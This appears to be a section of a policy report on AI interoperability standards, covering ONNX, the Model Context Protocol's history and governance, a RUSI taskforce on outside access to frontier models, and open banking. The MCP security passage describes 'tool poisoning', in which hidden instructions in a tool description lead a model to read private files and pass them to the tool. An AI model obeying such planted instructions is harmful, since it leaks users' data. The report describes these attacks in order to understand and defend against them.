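Some models contain operations that ONNX doesn't define. *On-Meter Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes this problem in a project to forecast solar power on electricity meters. The project used a graph convolutional network, a type of model for data about connected points, and the export failed because ONNX lacked some of the network's operations. ONNX lets developers define a custom operator and tell the exporter to use it. But a runtime can't execute that operator until someone supplies the code for it, so the file is no longer portable in the ordinary sense.

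A valid file can also fail to load because the program that wrote it and the program reading it support different versions of ONNX. Particle physicists use a tool called petrifyML to preserve their trained models for later researchers. *Enabling stable preservation of ML algorithms in high-energy physics with petrifyML* (2025) reports that, with default settings and version 1.18 of ONNX, the tool wrote files that version 1.22.0 of ONNX Runtime couldn't load. Requesting an older operator set fixed the problem. Other programs, such as Jolt Atlas, deliberately support only some of ONNX's operators, so a program said to "support ONNX" may not support a particular model.

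According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), ONNX defines the mathematics and number types for each operator, but not what should happen when a result is too large for its number type. Two runtimes could treat such a result differently and both follow the specification. Aircraft engineers can't accept that ambiguity, and a working group called SONNX has started to write a stricter profile for safety-related uses.

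### From Facebook to the Linux Foundation

ONNX began at Facebook as a PyTorch team project called Toffee. Facebook's researchers preferred PyTorch, but its products ran on another framework, Caffe2, so the company needed a way to convert models between the two even before it had any partners. Facebook and Microsoft announced the format together in September 2017.

Version 1.0 followed in December. Hernandez (2017) reported in *ONNX Open-Source AI Interoperability Format Is ‘Production-Ready’* that Amazon Web Services had by then joined the project and was adding ONNX support to the MXNet framework. AMD, Arm, Huawei, IBM, Intel and Qualcomm had announced their backing, and Nvidia had made its TensorRT software compatible. The first release worked best for models that interpret images, and Facebook's engineers said that support for language models, whose structure is less fixed, would come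 later.

Three months is very quick for a committee. Facebook and Microsoft arrived with a working design and the others joined it, which makes ONNX closer to Farrell and Saloner's hybrid than to their committee. The companies also had little to gain from having their own format win, because most of them made their money from chips, cloud services or advertising and gave their frameworks away. Chip makers benefited most obviously from a shared format, since a new chip that could read ONNX files could run models from several frameworks.

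On 14 November 2019 ONNX moved to the LF AI Foundation (2019), a part of the Linux Foundation. ONNX had 138 contributors and more than 30 registered companies at the time. Its licence, governance structure and working practices stayed the same, but the move gave outsiders some reassurance. Farrell and Simcoe explain that small firms hesitate to build on a leader's technology because the leader may later change the terms, and that the leader can promise not to by handing the technology to a standards organisation. Xerox's researchers did this with the Ethernet networking protocol, and OpenAI recently did something similar when it gave Open Responses to the Agentic AI Foundation.

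The LF AI Foundation's announcement lists 30 companies that had already put ONNX into products, including Apple, Intel and Tencent. Google, which developed TensorFlow, is not on the list. TensorFlow was the leading framework when ONNX appeared, so Google had the usual leader's reason to avoid a format that makes it easier to switch frameworks. This is an inference from the economics of standards, but it is consistent with which companies joined.

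Google didn't join ONNX, but TensorFlow models can still be converted to the format. ONNX's own engineers maintain the TensorFlow converter, whereas PyTorch's engineers maintain theirs. Models can also be converted from ONNX to TensorFlow. *GenAI for Energy-Efficient and Interference-Aware Compressed Sensing of GNSS Signals* (2026) used ONNX to move a PyTorch model into TensorFlow so that it could run on Google's Edge TPU chip. Google's consent was unnecessary because TensorFlow is open source and anyone can read how it represents a model. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI could write an equivalent converter for the internals of Claude or GPT-6.

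### How often conversion fails

The most detailed evidence on how well ONNX works comes from Jajal and colleagues. They invited about 2,200 users of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, to answer a survey, and received 92 valid responses. ONNX was the most popular conversion tool, with 39 users. Of the 54 people who answered a question about problems, 32 said they commonly had them, mostly crashes or a drop in performance after conversion. The response rate was 4 percent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

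They then examined 200 resolved bug reports, half from the PyTorch converter and half from the TensorFlow one. Nearly three quarters of the faults (148) occurred when the converter replaced a framework's operations with ONNX operators. The converter crashed in 112 cases, and in another 65 it produced a model that looked valid but gave wrong results, which is arguably worse because the user may not notice.

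Bug reports can't show how often conversion goes wrong, since few people report a success. So the team also converted thousands of models and compared each one's output before and after conversion. Some models came from Hugging Face, and the rest were synthetic networks that a program assembled at random from supported operators.

| Outcome | Real models, TensorFlow | Real models, PyTorch | Synthetic models, TensorFlow | Synthetic models, PyTorch |
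|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 1,761 | 1,761 | 1,820 | 1,724 |
| Failed in Hugging Face's own preparation step | 456 | 342 | – | – |
| Failed in the converter | 65 | 20 | 800 | 2 |
| ONNX Runtime could not load the file | 19 | 27 | 757 | 741 |
| Output changed | 9 | 11 | 220 | 100 |
| Success | 1,212 | 1,361 | 43 | 881 |

Among the real models that got past Hugging Face's preparation step, 93 percent of the TensorFlow versions and 96 percent of the PyTorch versions converted intact. Synthetic models did far worse, even though all their operators were supposedly supported. The threshold for a changed output was strict, at one ten-millionth. In the 32-bit arithmetic the synthetic models used, a single rounding step for a number near 1 is about that size, so some of the 320 mismatches may be harmless.

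Combinations of operators seem to matter more than any single operator. Faulty and correct conversions used almost the same operators, but 312 of the 320 mismatched synthetic models contained a sequence that never appeared in a correct one. The converters' test suites included very few of these sequences. A conformance test that checks operators individually would probably miss such faults. A similar test for an interface for reading and changing activations would have the same problem, because researchers are likely to try combinations that nobody planned for.

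Google's absence may have made ONNX's TensorFlow converter worse. Bug reports for that converter included 18 algorithmic errors, compared with six for PyTorch's, and Jajal and colleagues suspect that ONNX's engineers understood TensorFlow less well than its own developers did. On real models, though, the two converters performed about equally well. The bug data also date from 2023, and PyTorch has since moved to a new exporter. In *Export a PyTorch model to ONNX*, Wang, Chu and Crepaldi no longer recommend the old one.

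### Where ONNX is used in 2026

ONNX remains common where someone trains a fairly small model in one place and needs to run it in another, as in the recent browser, electricity-meter and satellite-navigation projects. ONNX has also become the usual format among researchers who try to prove mathematically that a network will behave within set limits. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) is a language for writing the properties they want to prove. It could work with other formats, but its designers assume ONNX because their field has widely adopted it.

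Developers mostly share large language models in formats other than ONNX. Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, holds little besides the weights and a short header that records the name, shape and number type of each array. People adopted it partly for security, because opening an older PyTorch file could run hidden code. GGUF comes from the developers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. It packs the weights into one file with the vocabulary and settings the model needs, and often stores the weights at reduced precision. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but about 35 at four bits.

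Neither format contains a full graph of the computation, because the instructions are in the software that loads the file. This suits language models because most share a similar design, and engineers can write very fast code for each family by hand. That code has to reuse results from earlier tokens and serve many users at once, which is awkward to express in a fixed graph. Many users also want to train a model further, so they need the weights back in PyTorch. ONNX can represent language models, but most of their users don't need a file that contains the full graph.

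A company published safetensors and an open-source project published GGUF, without a consortium behind either. People adopted both because they were useful, much as they had adopted chat completions.

An ONNX graph names every intermediate result, so someone with the file can have a runtime return the activations at a particular point, as research on internals requires. Rival companies have therefore already agreed on a way to describe what happens inside a network. But the file normally includes the weights, which closed developers won't release, and a converter that merges nodes for speed can remove the activation a researcher wants to see.

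### The RUSI taskforce

The nearest thing to a consortium for outside access to closed models is a taskforce run by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, May 2026) presents its results. The report draws on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, government, civil society and cybersecurity, mainly through three online workshops in late 2025. Google funded the work, though the report carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's.

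The taskforce started from the developers' worry that giving outsiders access creates security risks, which it sorted into seven categories. Someone might steal the model, learn enough about its training to rebuild its capabilities, tamper with it, or get round its safety controls. Sensitive material might leak by accident, an attacker might obtain an evaluator's credentials, or access might stay open after the evaluation ends. The report treats weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real-world harm, as a possible outcome of these risks.

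Hurel and colleagues then rated how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access. The ratings for ordinary queries and for the two types of access to internals follow.

| Risk | Queries and outputs | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | – |
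| Model manipulation | – | – | High |
| Bypassing safety controls | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts the evaluation | Medium | – | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |

The taskforce would have to split two columns of its table before anyone could use their discouraging ratings to judge an internals-access interface. "Reading internals" covers both weights and activations, and its theft risk is rated "high" mainly because someone could copy the weights directly. An interface that returned selected activations and kept the weights on the developer's servers would carry a smaller risk, though not zero, since activations can reveal a good deal about the weights. "Changing internals" covers both lasting changes to the weights and temporary changes to activations during one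 run. Its "high" rating for manipulation is partly due to backdoors and poisoning, which need a lasting change.

The ratings are also provisional, as Hurel and colleagues acknowledge. They rest on expert judgement, published research and public incidents, though many of the incidents had nothing to do with outside evaluation. In one that did involve researchers, Meta released its LLaMA model to approved outsiders in February 2023, and the full weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a strong argument against handing out weights, but a weaker one against hosted access.

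Hurel and colleagues found no shared international framework for giving third parties access to frontier models. Companies decide case by case, and people use the same words for different things. The report calls for shared tiers and suggests the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues had proposed a few months earlier, but it changes two of them. It allows partial access to selected activations at the middle level, AL2, where Charnock and colleagues' table allows none, and it adds the weights and training data to AL3. There is a fairly strong case for someone to maintain a fixed definition, since even a report that argues for common language changed the levels it borrowed.

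### What members can agree on and what they can refuse

A group like this could agree on many practical details, such as what AL2 includes, how quickly an evaluator must report a breach, when credentials expire, and what a request for activations should look like. Hurel and colleagues' list of safeguards already covers some of this, including automatic expiry, session logs and environments that prevent anyone from exporting data. Hurel and colleagues assign all the technical safeguards to developers, since only a developer can build the secure environment, and make most of the procedural and contractual ones a joint responsibility.

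The taskforce is still far from being another ONNX. It has published a vocabulary and recommendations, but no specification or software. It also left "sufficient access" undefined, which is what developers and evaluators disagree about most. That may have been the only way to get both sides to take part. Farrell and Simcoe note that committees often escape deadlock by standardising the parts they can compromise on and leaving the rest to each company, and for model internals the rest could easily include every operation that matters.

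ONNX didn't face this difficulty because, like chat completions, it didn't require anyone to reveal a model. Microsoft used ONNX models in Office, Bing and Skype and could keep the files to itself. The format made models easier to move for people who already had them. A consortium can't make a member open a closed model to outsiders. A company could help write the specification, endorse the tiers and keep offering AL1.

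Shared tiers might still put some pressure on that company. The access developers allow is hard to compare now because each negotiates privately and describes the result in its own terms. If they all reported access on the same scale, customers and regulators could see which had stopped at AL1.

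## The view that one developer must publish first, and the Model Context Protocol

A consortium's specification has no effect until a company implements it. In the mixed view, a single developer therefore starts by publishing a working specification before anyone else has agreed to it. Rivals adopt it because that takes less work than designing their own. A neutral foundation later takes it over so that rivals needn't worry about depending on the developer that wrote it.

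The strongest argument for this view is that one company can write a coherent design in months, and rivals can then test real software instead of debating proposals. But if that company never gives up control, everyone else has to follow changes they had no say in, as OpenAI's imitators did when it moved to the Responses API. Handing control to a foundation solves that problem, and a foundation works better when it takes over an interface people already use.

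The best recent example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. Its history is only indirect evidence about access to model internals, and some steps mattered more to its success than others.

### A hundred connections or 25

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* described the problem that every new data source needed its own custom connection to an AI system. The arithmetic is the same as for ONNX's translators. Connecting 5 AI applications to 20 services, such as calendars, databases and file stores, takes 5 × 20 = 100 connectors, or 5 + 20 = 25 pieces of software with a shared protocol. With the protocol, adding a twenty-first service takes one more piece of software instead of five.

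A protocol is less attractive to the first developer who adopts it. Connecting one application to 20 services takes 20 separate connectors without a protocol and 21 pieces of software with one. The protocol saves work only once a second application uses it, when the totals are 40 connectors without it and 22 pieces of software with it. The second developer benefits much more than the first, because writing one piece of software gives the application access to all 20 services at once.

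Anthropic accepted this burden and wrote some of the services' software itself. It launched MCP with ready-made connections to Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, Git, Postgres and Puppeteer, and with SDKs for writing others. Apollo and the payments company Block had already built MCP into their systems. Anthropic could also use the protocol whether or not anyone else adopted it. Mike Krieger, its chief product officer at the time, later said MCP began as an internal project to solve a problem for Anthropic's own teams.

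MCP was modeled on the Language Server Protocol (LSP), which the MCP specification credits as an inspiration. Microsoft created LSP for its Visual Studio Code editor and published it in 2016 with the support of Red Hat and Codenvy. Before then, the makers of each code editor had to write their own tools for each programming language to flag errors, suggest completions and jump to a function's definition. With LSP, a single "language server" for Python can do this in any editor that has an LSP client. MCP adopted LSP's division into clients and servers, its opening exchange of capabilities, and its message format, JSON-RPC, which is a simple convention for calling a function in another program.

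LSP fits only part of the mixed view. Microsoft published it first and the makers of rival editors then adopted it, but Microsoft still maintains the specification. The rivals evidently felt safe enough to use LSP without a foundation maintaining it.

### How a model reaches an outside tool

In MCP, the host is the application the user sees, such as Claude's desktop app or a code editor. A server is a program that provides access to a resource, such as a folder or a company's database. The host creates a client for each server it connects to, and the client exchanges messages with that server. The Model Context Protocol architecture makes the host responsible for permissions and for getting the user's consent.

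On the day of the launch, Willison explained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) that a server can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are operations the model can call, such as a search. Resources are content, such as a document, that the application can add to what the model reads. Prompts are templates with blanks to fill in, such as a standard request to review code.

Until July 2026, every connection began with a handshake. The client sent an `initialize` request containing its name, the protocol version it used and the optional features it supported. The server replied with its own version and features, and the client confirmed that it was ready. This exchange let an older client work with a newer server, since each had received details of what the other supported. In the current version, every request carries the client's details, and a client can look up a server's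 features in advance with a `server/discover` request.

Suppose a library runs a server with a tool called `find_book`. The client first asks for the server's list of tools. The entry for `find_book` gives its name, a sentence describing it and a schema showing that it needs a piece of text called `title`. The host passes this description to the model along with the user's question, which is whether the library has *Middlemarch*. The model then produces a tool call in its supplier's own format, much as in the chat completions loop, and the client turns it into an MCP request. Without the version and client details, the request looks like this:

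```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_book",
            "arguments": {"title": "Middlemarch"}}}
```

The server searches the catalogue and sends back a result with the same `id`, so that the client can match it to the request:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {"content": [{"type": "text",
                         "text": "Two copies, one on loan"}]}}
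```

The host adds this text to the conversation, and the model writes its answer. The server never contacts the model directly and works regardless of which company made the model.

The project's introduction, Model Context Protocol (2026), compares MCP to a USB-C port. The comparison is apt because MCP standardizes the connection and specifies very little about what is on the other end. Two libraries could give the same tool different names, such as `find_book` and `catalogue_search`, and a model could use either by reading its description. Anthropic therefore had much less to get others to agree on. ONNX had to define its operators precisely, because a runtime can't work out what an operator does from a written description. An interface to model internals would be closer to ONNX, because researchers need to know exactly which numbers their programs are reading.

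### From one desktop app to its rivals

Soria Parra, an Anthropic engineer, suggested the protocol to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, in the summer of 2024. They spent a few months building it, and Anthropic released it on 25 November. In the first version, Claude's desktop app started servers on the user's computer and exchanged text with them. A new version in March 2025 added proper support for remote servers and for authorization, which lets a user allow a program to act on an account held elsewhere.

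Rivals adopted MCP that spring. Microsoft added it to Copilot Studio, its product for building business agents, in March. Later that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced support across the company's products, starting with its library for building agents. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in April that Gemini would support it. In May, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub joined the project's steering group. In October, OpenAI used MCP as the basis of its Apps SDK, which lets other companies put their apps inside ChatGPT.

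On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund that it co-founded with Block and OpenAI within the Linux Foundation. ONNX had moved to the Linux Foundation six years earlier. The Stack reports that Block approached the Linux Foundation after releasing goose, its software for building agents, in January 2025, and that Anthropic had similar plans for MCP. The two companies decided that one foundation would be stronger than two, and OpenAI soon joined with AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a project.

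Anthropic's rivals gave familiar reasons for joining the foundation. In the launch announcement, Agentic AI Foundation (2025), Google's Richard Seroter said that new technology needs shared standards to spread widely, and Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services (AWS) said a neutral home would let developers invest in MCP with confidence. But OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all adopted MCP at least six months before the foundation existed, so fear of depending on Anthropic hadn't stopped them. The foundation may have reassured smaller firms or encouraged deeper investment, but it can't explain why the largest rivals adopted MCP.

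### What the counts measure

MCP's growth is usually measured by downloads of its SDKs. The Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement reported 97 million a month when Anthropic donated the protocol. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the SDKs had more than 700 million downloads in 30 days and more than 5 billion in total, over 4.5 billion of them in the past year.

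These figures come from package registries, the public sites that supply software libraries to programmers' machines. A registry counts every download, and many companies' automated systems download a fresh copy each time they test a program, so one busy team can account for thousands. The count can also understate use, because a server that is installed once and used by a million people may count as one download. The total includes copies that arrive as part of larger packages, even if no one uses the MCP part. The sevenfold rise in a year is good evidence that MCP is spreading among developers, but it doesn't show how many people use it or how often.

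Counts of servers are even weaker evidence. On the same day in December 2025, the foundation reported more than 10,000 "published" servers, while the MCP project called its 10,000 servers "active". These words aren't equivalent, since anyone can publish a server that nobody connects to. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) lists just over 950 servers in Claude's own directory, which Anthropic says millions of people use every day. That figure undercounts the servers in use because it leaves out those that companies run privately and those that connect only to other applications.

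Traffic would be a better measure, but only scattered figures exist. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, says agents now make nearly 20 percent of its customers' interactive queries each month and credits MCP. *Explaining MCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes how assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini use MCP to read reports on advertising campaigns. These examples show that particular businesses use MCP, though Honeycomb's figure comes from a testimonial for a new release.

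### Who controls the money and who controls the specification

The foundation's largest backers are its eight platinum members: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to The Stack, each paid $350,000, for a total of $2.8 million. Gold membership costs $200,000, so the 18 companies that had joined at that level by the launch would add $3.6 million. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that its membership had grown to 305 organisations by October 2026, and EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026) reports that it now supports ten projects.

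None of that money buys a vote on the protocol. The people who decide what goes into MCP sit in a separate structure.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Governing Board | Representatives of the platinum members and one for the gold members | Budget, investments, recruitment of members and approval of new projects |
| Technical Committee | One person from each platinum member | Requirements for new projects and review of their applications |
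| MCP Core Maintainers | Eight individuals, including the two Lead Maintainers | Direction of the specification and decisions on proposed changes |
| MCP Lead Maintainers | David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky | Veto over any decision by other maintainers; appointment and removal of Core Maintainers |

The chair of the Agentic AI Foundation's Governing Board comes from AWS and the treasurer from Google. Anthropic's representative is an intellectual property lawyer. But Anthropic has kept a great deal of technical influence, as both Lead Maintainers work there. Delimarsky, formerly of Microsoft, was already at Anthropic when he became the second Lead Maintainer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Core Maintainers also include people from OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS.

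The Model Context Protocol's governance rules reserve no seats for companies, and maintainers keep their roles if they change employers. But only a Lead Maintainer can propose a change to the rules. The other six Core Maintainers therefore couldn't call a vote to abolish the Lead Maintainers' veto, even though together they have the two-thirds majority needed to change the rules. MCP is neutral in who may use it and who owns its name, but two employees of the company that created it still have the final say on its design.

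Rivals have other protection. New code and specifications come under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone dissatisfied with MCP's direction can copy the specification and develop it separately. They would have to call it something else, because the Linux Foundation holds the trademarks. The Linux Foundation company that hosts the project must also approve any change to the governance rules. Anthropic could veto a feature, but it couldn't suddenly start charging for the protocol or forbid a competitor to use the existing version.

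David Nalley of AWS, the board's chair, offers the best evidence that the foundation made a practical difference. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026), he credits neutral governance with enabling OpenAI and Anthropic to develop MCP Apps together. This extension lets a server send an interactive form or chart that appears inside the conversation, and ChatGPT, Claude and Visual Studio Code all support it. However, the two companies had published a joint proposal for it in November 2025, a few weeks before the foundation launched, so they were evidently willing to work together while MCP still belonged to Anthropic.

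### Why ChatGPT plugins did not become common

OpenAI had tried something similar in March 2023, more than a year and a half before Anthropic, when it introduced ChatGPT plugins. The first partners included Expedia, Instacart and Slack. To make a plugin, a company published a short file about itself and a description of its web interface in OpenAPI, an existing format. ChatGPT read the description and could then call the company's service, for example to look up flights.

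OpenAI had a published plugin format, well-known partners and far more users than Anthropic. Microsoft said in May 2023 that it would adopt the format for its own assistants. But OpenAI replaced plugins with custom versions of ChatGPT that could call outside services in much the same way, and it stopped supporting plugins in April 2024.

The most important difference from MCP was probably that OpenAI didn't provide a general client for plugins that any developer could add to a code editor or a company's internal assistant. It designed plugins to bring other companies' services into ChatGPT, where it reviewed them and listed them in its own store. Raza Habib, the head of the software company Humanloop, published notes from a meeting with Altman in May 2023. According to the notes, Altman said that companies thought they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT but really wanted ChatGPT inside their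 apps. Companies could use MCP for either arrangement.

Plugins also needed a service on the public web, while the first MCP servers ran on the user's computer and could open local files. That suited programmers, who were the first people to use AI agents heavily.

Language models were much worse at choosing and calling tools in early 2023 than when MCP appeared, so plugins might have failed even with a better design. Their failure still rules out the simplest version of the mixed view, because it shows that a leading developer can publish first, attract partners and persuade another large company to follow, and still have the format disappear a year later.

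### The July 2026 rewrite

Some programmers thought Anthropic donated MCP too soon. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* quotes a comment on the forum Hacker News that the protocol was barely a year old, still turbulent and unproven. The commenter was right about the turbulence, because less than eight months later the maintainers released version 2026-07-28, the largest revision since the launch, which removed the opening handshake.

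The new version of the protocol removes sessions because they didn't suit large services. Previously, a remote server received an `initialize` request and returned a session identifier, which the client had to attach to every later request. A popular service runs on many machines, but only the machine that started the session had a record of it. The company running the service had to either send each user back to the same machine or give all its machines a shared store of sessions. Now each request contains everything the server needs, so any machine can answer it. The release candidate's announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), compares this to ordinary web traffic.

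Servers can still ask the user a question. If a tool is about to delete three files, the server can reply that it needs confirmation and include a short record of its progress. The client asks the user, then repeats the original request with the answer and the record attached, so a different machine can finish the job. Supabase, which hosts databases, plans to use this to confirm the cost of a new project with the user before creating it.

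These changes broke existing software, but adapting to them took fairly little work. The main SDKs remained compatible with older versions, as GitHub (2026) told its users when it added support a few days early. AWS contributed an extension for long-running tasks, and employees of Google Cloud, Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the release in the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement.

The maintainers also adopted rules to make later changes less disruptive. They must now give at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. A proposed addition to the core specification can't become final until someone has written a matching conformance test. No one ever required such tests for copies of chat completions. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) schedules new versions for every March and September. The next is due on 30 March 2027, and proposals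 that aren't ready will have to wait for a later one.

### Security faults and their fixes

Developers normally register an application with a service before the application can use people's accounts there. MCP clients often haven't been registered with a server beforehand, because a user can connect any client to any server. Nalley, drawing on a talk by Paul Carleton of Anthropic, explains that attackers can exploit this to trick users into granting access.

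One example is the mix-up attack. Suppose a user's application connects to a legitimate server and a malicious one, each with its own login service. The user starts to log in to the malicious server, but its login service redirects the browser to the legitimate login service, which issues a one-time code. The application still has the login recorded under the malicious service, so it sends the code there, and the attacker can exchange it for access to the user's account on the legitimate server.

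The July version requires clients to check the `iss` field, which names the login service that issued the code, before using the code. This stops the attack when the field is present. But login services are only advised to include it, and the maintainers plan for a future version to require clients to reject responses without it. They have also tied each client's credentials to the service that issued them and begun to phase out a method that let unknown clients register themselves automatically. In the replacement method, a client identifies itself with a web address where its developer publishes the client's details.

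Better logins don't protect users from a malicious server they have knowingly connected. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated "tool poisoning", in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. The model reads the whole description, but the user may see only the tool's name. In the demonstration, the description of a tool for adding two numbers included instructions to read the user's private files and pass their contents to the tool as an extra argument. Changing the message format can't remove this weakness, because it comes from the free-text descriptions that make new tools easy to add.

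Faults in individual programs are easier to fix. In July 2025 researchers at JFrog, another security company, disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote, a widely used adapter for connecting to remote servers. The flaw let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer. Users could fix it by installing an updated version.

MCP's identity system still assumes that a person approves access in a browser, but many agents now run on cloud servers while their users are away. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) makes it a priority to give servers a standard way to recognise such agents. Shortly after the donation, the Gartner analyst Jim Scheibmeir told CIO Dive that security worries and frequent updates were obstacles for companies adopting MCP. The July release addressed the security worries partly through further changes that companies have to keep up with.

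### Could agents use the command line instead?

Some programmers argue that agents don't need MCP. A coding agent can already type commands into a terminal, and models have learned thousands of commands from their training data. For example, an agent can list the open issues in a GitHub project by running GitHub's command-line program. Armin Ronacher, one of these programmers, argued in July 2025 that command-line tools take up less of the text a model can hold at once than MCP tools do, and are easier to combine.

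Tool descriptions can add a lot of text for the model to read. Suppose a host connects to 20 servers with 10 tools each, and each description takes 200 tokens. The model has to read 20 × 10 × 200 = 40,000 tokens before the user asks anything. With a command line, the agent can look up a program's instructions only when it needs them and filter a long result before the model reads it. Hosts can reduce the problem by loading tool descriptions on demand, but that takes extra engineering to fix a problem the command line largely avoids.

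The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) summarises an April 2026 panel at which four of MCP's maintainers mostly conceded that command-line tools suit a programmer supervising an agent on their own machine. Nick Cooper of OpenAI said "there's not going to be one protocol through them all". The maintainers defended MCP as a way to control agents. Clare Liguori of AWS argued that it gives companies a clear place to see that an agent is acting, check its identity and restrict what it can do. By contrast, an agent with a terminal may be able to run anything its user can.

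This claim is narrower than the "universal" standard announced at launch, and it comes from people with a stake in MCP, but it is persuasive for a bank or hospital, though less so for a lone programmer. Downloads kept growing after the panel, so command-line tools haven't displaced MCP, though they may be doing some of the work it would otherwise do.

An embedded evaluator with a command line on the developer's machines could be in a similar position to the lone programmer, and would notice the lack of a shared interface mainly when moving to another company.

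### What Anthropic gave up and what its rivals kept

By publishing MCP, Anthropic gave up the chance to have connectors that worked only with Claude, which would have made it harder for customers to leave. Anthropic also paid for the design, the SDKs and the first servers, which its competitors then used for free, and it later gave away the name.

Anthropic probably gave up little by sharing the protocol. Claude had far fewer users than ChatGPT in 2024, and few companies would have written a connector for Claude alone. Even OpenAI had struggled to sustain a collection of plugins for ChatGPT. A shared protocol gave outside developers a reason to write connectors, which Claude could then use. Anthropic kept its models proprietary and, through the Lead Maintainers, still has considerable power over how MCP develops.

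Its rivals risked even less. OpenAI had already dropped its plugins when it adopted MCP, so it had no competing format to defend. A company that wrote a client could connect its models to every compatible server and still keep its own app store, prices and agents. No large AI company made much of its money from connectors. In the two-firm game, this means that the winner's extra prize, D, was small, and all of the companies gained from C.

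With MCP, AI companies wrote the clients, while other businesses, such as Figma and Zoom, ran the servers and decided which of their data and functions to expose. With an interface to model internals, researchers would write the clients, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have to run the servers. Figma opened its design software because agents bring it customers, whereas a developer that copied another's internals interface would get some ready-made research tools in return for exposing part of its own model.

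## The regulatory view and interfaces required by law

A developer may delay exposing its model if it would gain little more than some research tools. The regulatory view holds that such a developer will wait until a law requires access, because most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Academics get results to publish, governments and customers get earlier warning of dangerous behaviour, and rival developers can read the papers.

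Suppose that opening a model's internals costs its developer 10 and brings it 4, while outsiders gain 20. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem. The developer refuses, although everyone together would be 14 better off. If *b* is the developer's own benefit, *B* is everyone else's and *c* is the cost, voluntary opening fails whenever

*b* < *c* < *b* + *B*

Network effects give a developer little extra reason to open up, because a shared interface makes each researcher's tools work on more models, which mostly raises *B*. A law can lower *c*, because part of the cost is the fear of falling behind rivals that stay closed. If that fear accounts for 3 of the 10, a duty on every developer lowers the cost to 7. That is still more than the 4 the developer gains, so it opens up only because the law requires it.

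Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, come closest to arguing this for model internals. They write that under self-regulation, market incentives conflict with what society needs, and they want outside assessors to have controlled but substantial access to internals. They note that EU law already requires outside assessment of high-risk medical devices and audits of very large online platforms that include access to source code. They concede that the infrastructure for such assessments of AI barely exists, but they think delay would let poor practices become norms.

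British banking and American health records are more useful precedents than platform audits or existing AI interfaces, because in both cases the authorities required a particular interface. Platform audits are a precedent for compulsory access, but an auditor can read source code with ordinary tools and doesn't need a new interface. Chat completions, ONNX and MCP all spread without any legal obligation, so they offer no evidence about interfaces required by law.

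### Open banking in the UK

Before open banking, British budgeting apps usually asked customers for their bank passwords, logged in as them and copied the figures from the bank's web pages. This kind of adapter, known as "screen scraping", was insecure and broke whenever the bank redesigned its site.

The banks had little reason to provide anything better, since a rival can use a customer's transaction history to make that customer a better offer. In August 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that the large banks didn't have to compete hard enough for customers. Only about 3 percent of personal customers changed banks in a year. In February 2017 the CMA ordered the nine largest current-account providers in Great Britain and Northern Ireland to adopt a common API and to pay for a new body to write it.

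That body, the Open Banking Implementation Entity, wrote the specification with banks and financial technology firms. It built on an outline published a year before the order by a working group set up at the Treasury's request. The login process used OAuth, an existing convention for letting one program act on an account held elsewhere. The entity's trustee, whom the CMA had to approve, could settle questions the participants couldn't agree on, much like Farrell and Simcoe's neutral outsider.

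When a customer connects an app, the app sends them to their bank to log in and approve the connection. The bank then gives the app a token, a string of characters that grants limited access. The app sends the token with each request and receives balances or transactions in the common format, without seeing the customer's password. The Financial Conduct Authority decides which firms may use the system, while a separate body sets the format.

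The banks had to open customers' accounts to authorised apps by 13 January 2018, 11 months after the order. Several missed the date and got extra time. In September 2024, more than seven years after the order, the CMA announced that all nine had completed the programme.

Customers were also slow to adopt open banking, which had about a million users at the start of 2020, 5 million in early 2022, 10 million in mid-2024 and 15 million in mid-2025. An observer judging it after two years would probably have called it a failure.

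Early quality was poor, partly for reasons other than the data format. Banks put customers through long and confusing login pages, and many people gave up halfway. The entity responded in 2018 with guidelines on what customers should see, and it pressed banks to let people approve a connection in their banking app. It also published figures on how reliably and quickly each bank's API responded. The nine banks had to pay for this continuous checking.

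### FHIR and American health records

US regulators mandated an existing specification, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). Grahame Grieve, an Australian software architect, wrote the first draft in 2011. HL7, a long-established standards organisation for health data, adopted it and published it for anyone to use.

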